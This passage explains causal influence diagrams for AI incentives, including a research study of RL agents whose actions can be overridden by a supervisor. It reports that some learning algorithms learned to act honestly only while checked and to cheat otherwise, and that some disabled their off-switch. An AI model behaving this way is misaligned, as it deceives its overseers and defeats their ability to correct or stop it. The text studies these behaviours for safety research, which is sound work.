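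He therefore defines four versions of each incentive. In each version, we fix the agent's policy for all decisions but one and ask whether the incentive is present at that one. The versions differ in which policies we check. "A" stands for all policies, "E" for at least one, and "pre-optimal" means we include policies that aren't optimal. The last column of the table adds a faulty lock that also opens whenever the first dial is at 0.

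| Version | The incentive must be present for | Original lock | Faulty lock |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-pre-optimal | Every policy | No | No |
| A-optimal | Every optimal policy | Yes | No |
| E-optimal | At least one optimal policy | Yes | Yes |
| E-pre-optimal | At least one policy | Yes | Yes |

With the faulty lock, setting the first dial to 0 is also optimal, and the second dial then makes no difference. Each version in the table implies the ones below it, because the optimal policies are a subset of all policies. The chatbot that shared its user's utility had an A-optimal ICI on her request, since the incentive was present under both of its optimal policies.

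A principal who wants to forbid an incentive should require that the E-optimal version be absent, or the E-pre-optimal version if the agent is still learning. She can use the graphical criteria by redrawing all the other decisions as chance nodes and applying the single-decision criterion to the one that remains. If that criterion rules out the incentive, all four versions are absent, because any fixed policy for the other decisions is one of the functions those chance nodes could have had.

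### Algorithms that act on different diagrams

Two systems with the same environment and rewards can also need different diagrams because they learn differently. In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) study agents whose actions may be overridden, as when a supervisor interrupts a robot or a damaged motor distorts its movements. In their model, the environment contains a rule $P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$, which gives the probability that action $a$ actually happens in state $s$ when the agent's policy is $\pi$.

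They compare four learning algorithms. Evolution strategies try out variations of a whole policy and keep what raises the total reward, so they take every effect of an override into account. The other three update a table of estimates. After an action earns reward $R$ and leads to state $S'$, Q-learning moves its estimate for that action towards

$R + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(S', a')$,

where $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. The formula assumes that the agent will carry out the best next action without interference. Sarsa replaces the maximum with the estimate for a particular next action. In virtual Sarsa, this is the action the agent's own policy picks, and in empirical Sarsa it is the action that actually happens after any override.

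Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa, if they explore enough, learn the policy that would be best if nobody ever overrode their actions. The right diagram for these algorithms therefore shows overrides having no effect on actions, although they do in the real environment. Empirical Sarsa accounts for overrides of its future actions but not of its present one, and it may fail to settle on a policy.

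They tested the algorithms in a small environment with a supervisor. The agent chooses between a simulated task and a real one, but 10% of the time it ends up in the one it didn't choose. In the simulation, honest work earns 0 and cheating earns 1. In the real task, honest work earns 2 and cheating earns 3. Before the agent acts in the real task, the supervisor runs its policy in the simulation. If the agent cheats in the simulation, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent loses 3. The table shows the policy each algorithm learned in all 100 training runs, and the average reward that follows from these payoffs.

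| Algorithm | Task it chooses | In the simulation | In the real task | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Real | Cheats | Tries to cheat | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Real | Cheats | Tries to cheat | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulated | Cheats | Tries to cheat | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Real | Works honestly | Cheats | 2.7 |

An agent that chose the real task and always worked honestly would average a reward of 1.8. Evolution strategies learned to behave well only while the supervisor was checking, which earned the agent more but was worse for the supervisor. Langlois and Everitt suggest that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa are arguably preferable despite their low rewards, because they make it obvious to the supervisor that the rewards are wrong.

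In a second environment, a supervisor could interrupt the agent unless it first disabled its off-switch. Evolution strategies and empirical Sarsa disabled the switch, while Q-learning and virtual Sarsa left it alone. A third environment contained a bottle of whisky that gave a small reward but made many of the agent's later actions random. Only Q-learning and virtual Sarsa drank the whisky, because they also ignored its effect on their later actions. A designer can avoid this by telling the algorithm which action it intended instead of which one was carried out, so that the algorithm treats the effects of whisky as part of the environment.

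Earlier researchers had suspected that an algorithm's behaviour depends on whether it learns from the policy it is following, as Sarsa does, or about a different one, as Q-learning does. Virtual Sarsa is a counterexample, since it learns from its own policy but behaves like Q-learning. A principal can predict the wrong behaviour from an accurate diagram of the environment. For example, a diagram of the off-switch environment that included the override would wrongly suggest that a Q-learner will disable the switch.

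Kenton and colleagues later redrew the diagram that Langlois and Everitt used. In the original, the agent's policy was an ordinary decision with an arrow into it from the override rule, so a reader could think the agent sees each override before it acts. In the new version, the override rule is a mechanism that the policy has adapted to during training.

### Other agents that respond

Single-agent diagrams treat everyone else as part of the environment. Everitt and colleagues illustrate diagrams for several agents with a shop that charges full or half price and a customer who sees the price and decides whether to buy. The customer might threaten to buy only at half price, but the threat isn't credible if he wants the product enough that he would rather pay full price than go without. The diagram shows his decision as a smaller game that one can solve first, and the shop can then set its price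 knowing how he will respond.

Diagrams like these must distinguish interventions made before the agents choose their policies, which the agents can adapt to, from those made afterwards, which they can't. A single-agent model can often ignore this distinction. Kenton and colleagues take it from *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) and build their mechanism nodes on it. For example, the shop might offer more discounts if the rent on its unsold stock rises before it sets its pricing policy, but a later rise would only add to its costs.

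Nobody has yet worked out the incentive criteria for several agents. Carey expects that they would rule out some incentives that the single-agent criteria permit, because a rational opponent won't behave in every way that a chance node could. He also warns that the single-agent criteria can wrongly rule an incentive out. Suppose each of two programs decides whether to do the other a favour worth 10, and neither sees the other's choice. No path leads from the first program's decision to its own utility, so under the criteria it has no incentives. But suppose the second program can read the first one's code, and does favours only for programs written to do them. The first program's policy now affects its own utility by changing the second program's policy, along a path that the ordinary diagram doesn't contain. Kenton and colleagues discuss this structure and leave open which agents would learn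 to exploit it.

The recent paper *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* extends single-agent models with limits on what an agent can choose, inputs whose probabilities the modeller leaves open, and a way of joining small models into larger ones. Its first example is a consumer who seems to make three decisions: how much to spend now, how much to save and how much to spend later. If she has 10 and spends 6 now, she has saved 4, and in the last period it is best to spend everything. She has only one real choice, so this is another case where the number of decisions in a diagram depends partly on who draws it. The framework can also model how an agent forms its memories, so a modeller could ask whether the agent has an incentive to influence what it will remember. The framework doesn't yet cover several agents.

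### Knowing enough, but not everything

Carey thinks the criteria work best when an expert knows which variables influence which, but not the functions that relate them. Without knowing the influences, a principal can't draw the diagram's arrows, and a principal who knows all the functions doesn't need the criteria. People designing a system are often in this middle position, because they determine many of the arrows when they choose what the system sees and what it is rewarded for. Some situations don't fit a fixed diagram at all. For example, a variable may exist only in some courses of events. A patient's recovery time exists only if she survives, so the effect of setting it may be undefined if she dies.

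Removing an incentive can take more knowledge than detecting it. To give a recommender a path-specific objective, the designer needs either the system's own model of how posts change opinions or a forecast of how opinions would develop without the recommender. Carey observes that most leading AI systems don't use explicit causal models and that data on users may be expensive. This may explain why few researchers had applied the incentive concepts in practice by 2024.

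Carey considers whether the agent itself could supply the missing knowledge. Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved in 2024 that an agent which achieves its goals across a sufficiently wide range of interventions must have learned the causal structure of its environment, so a designer might be able to read the diagram out of the agent. Carey sees three obstacles. Real systems adapt to only some changes, so they may have learned only part of the structure. That part may be spread over millions of weights, which would make it hard to find or edit. And the theorem covers only the effects of interventions, which aren't enough to determine nested counterfactuals like the one in the definition of an ICI.
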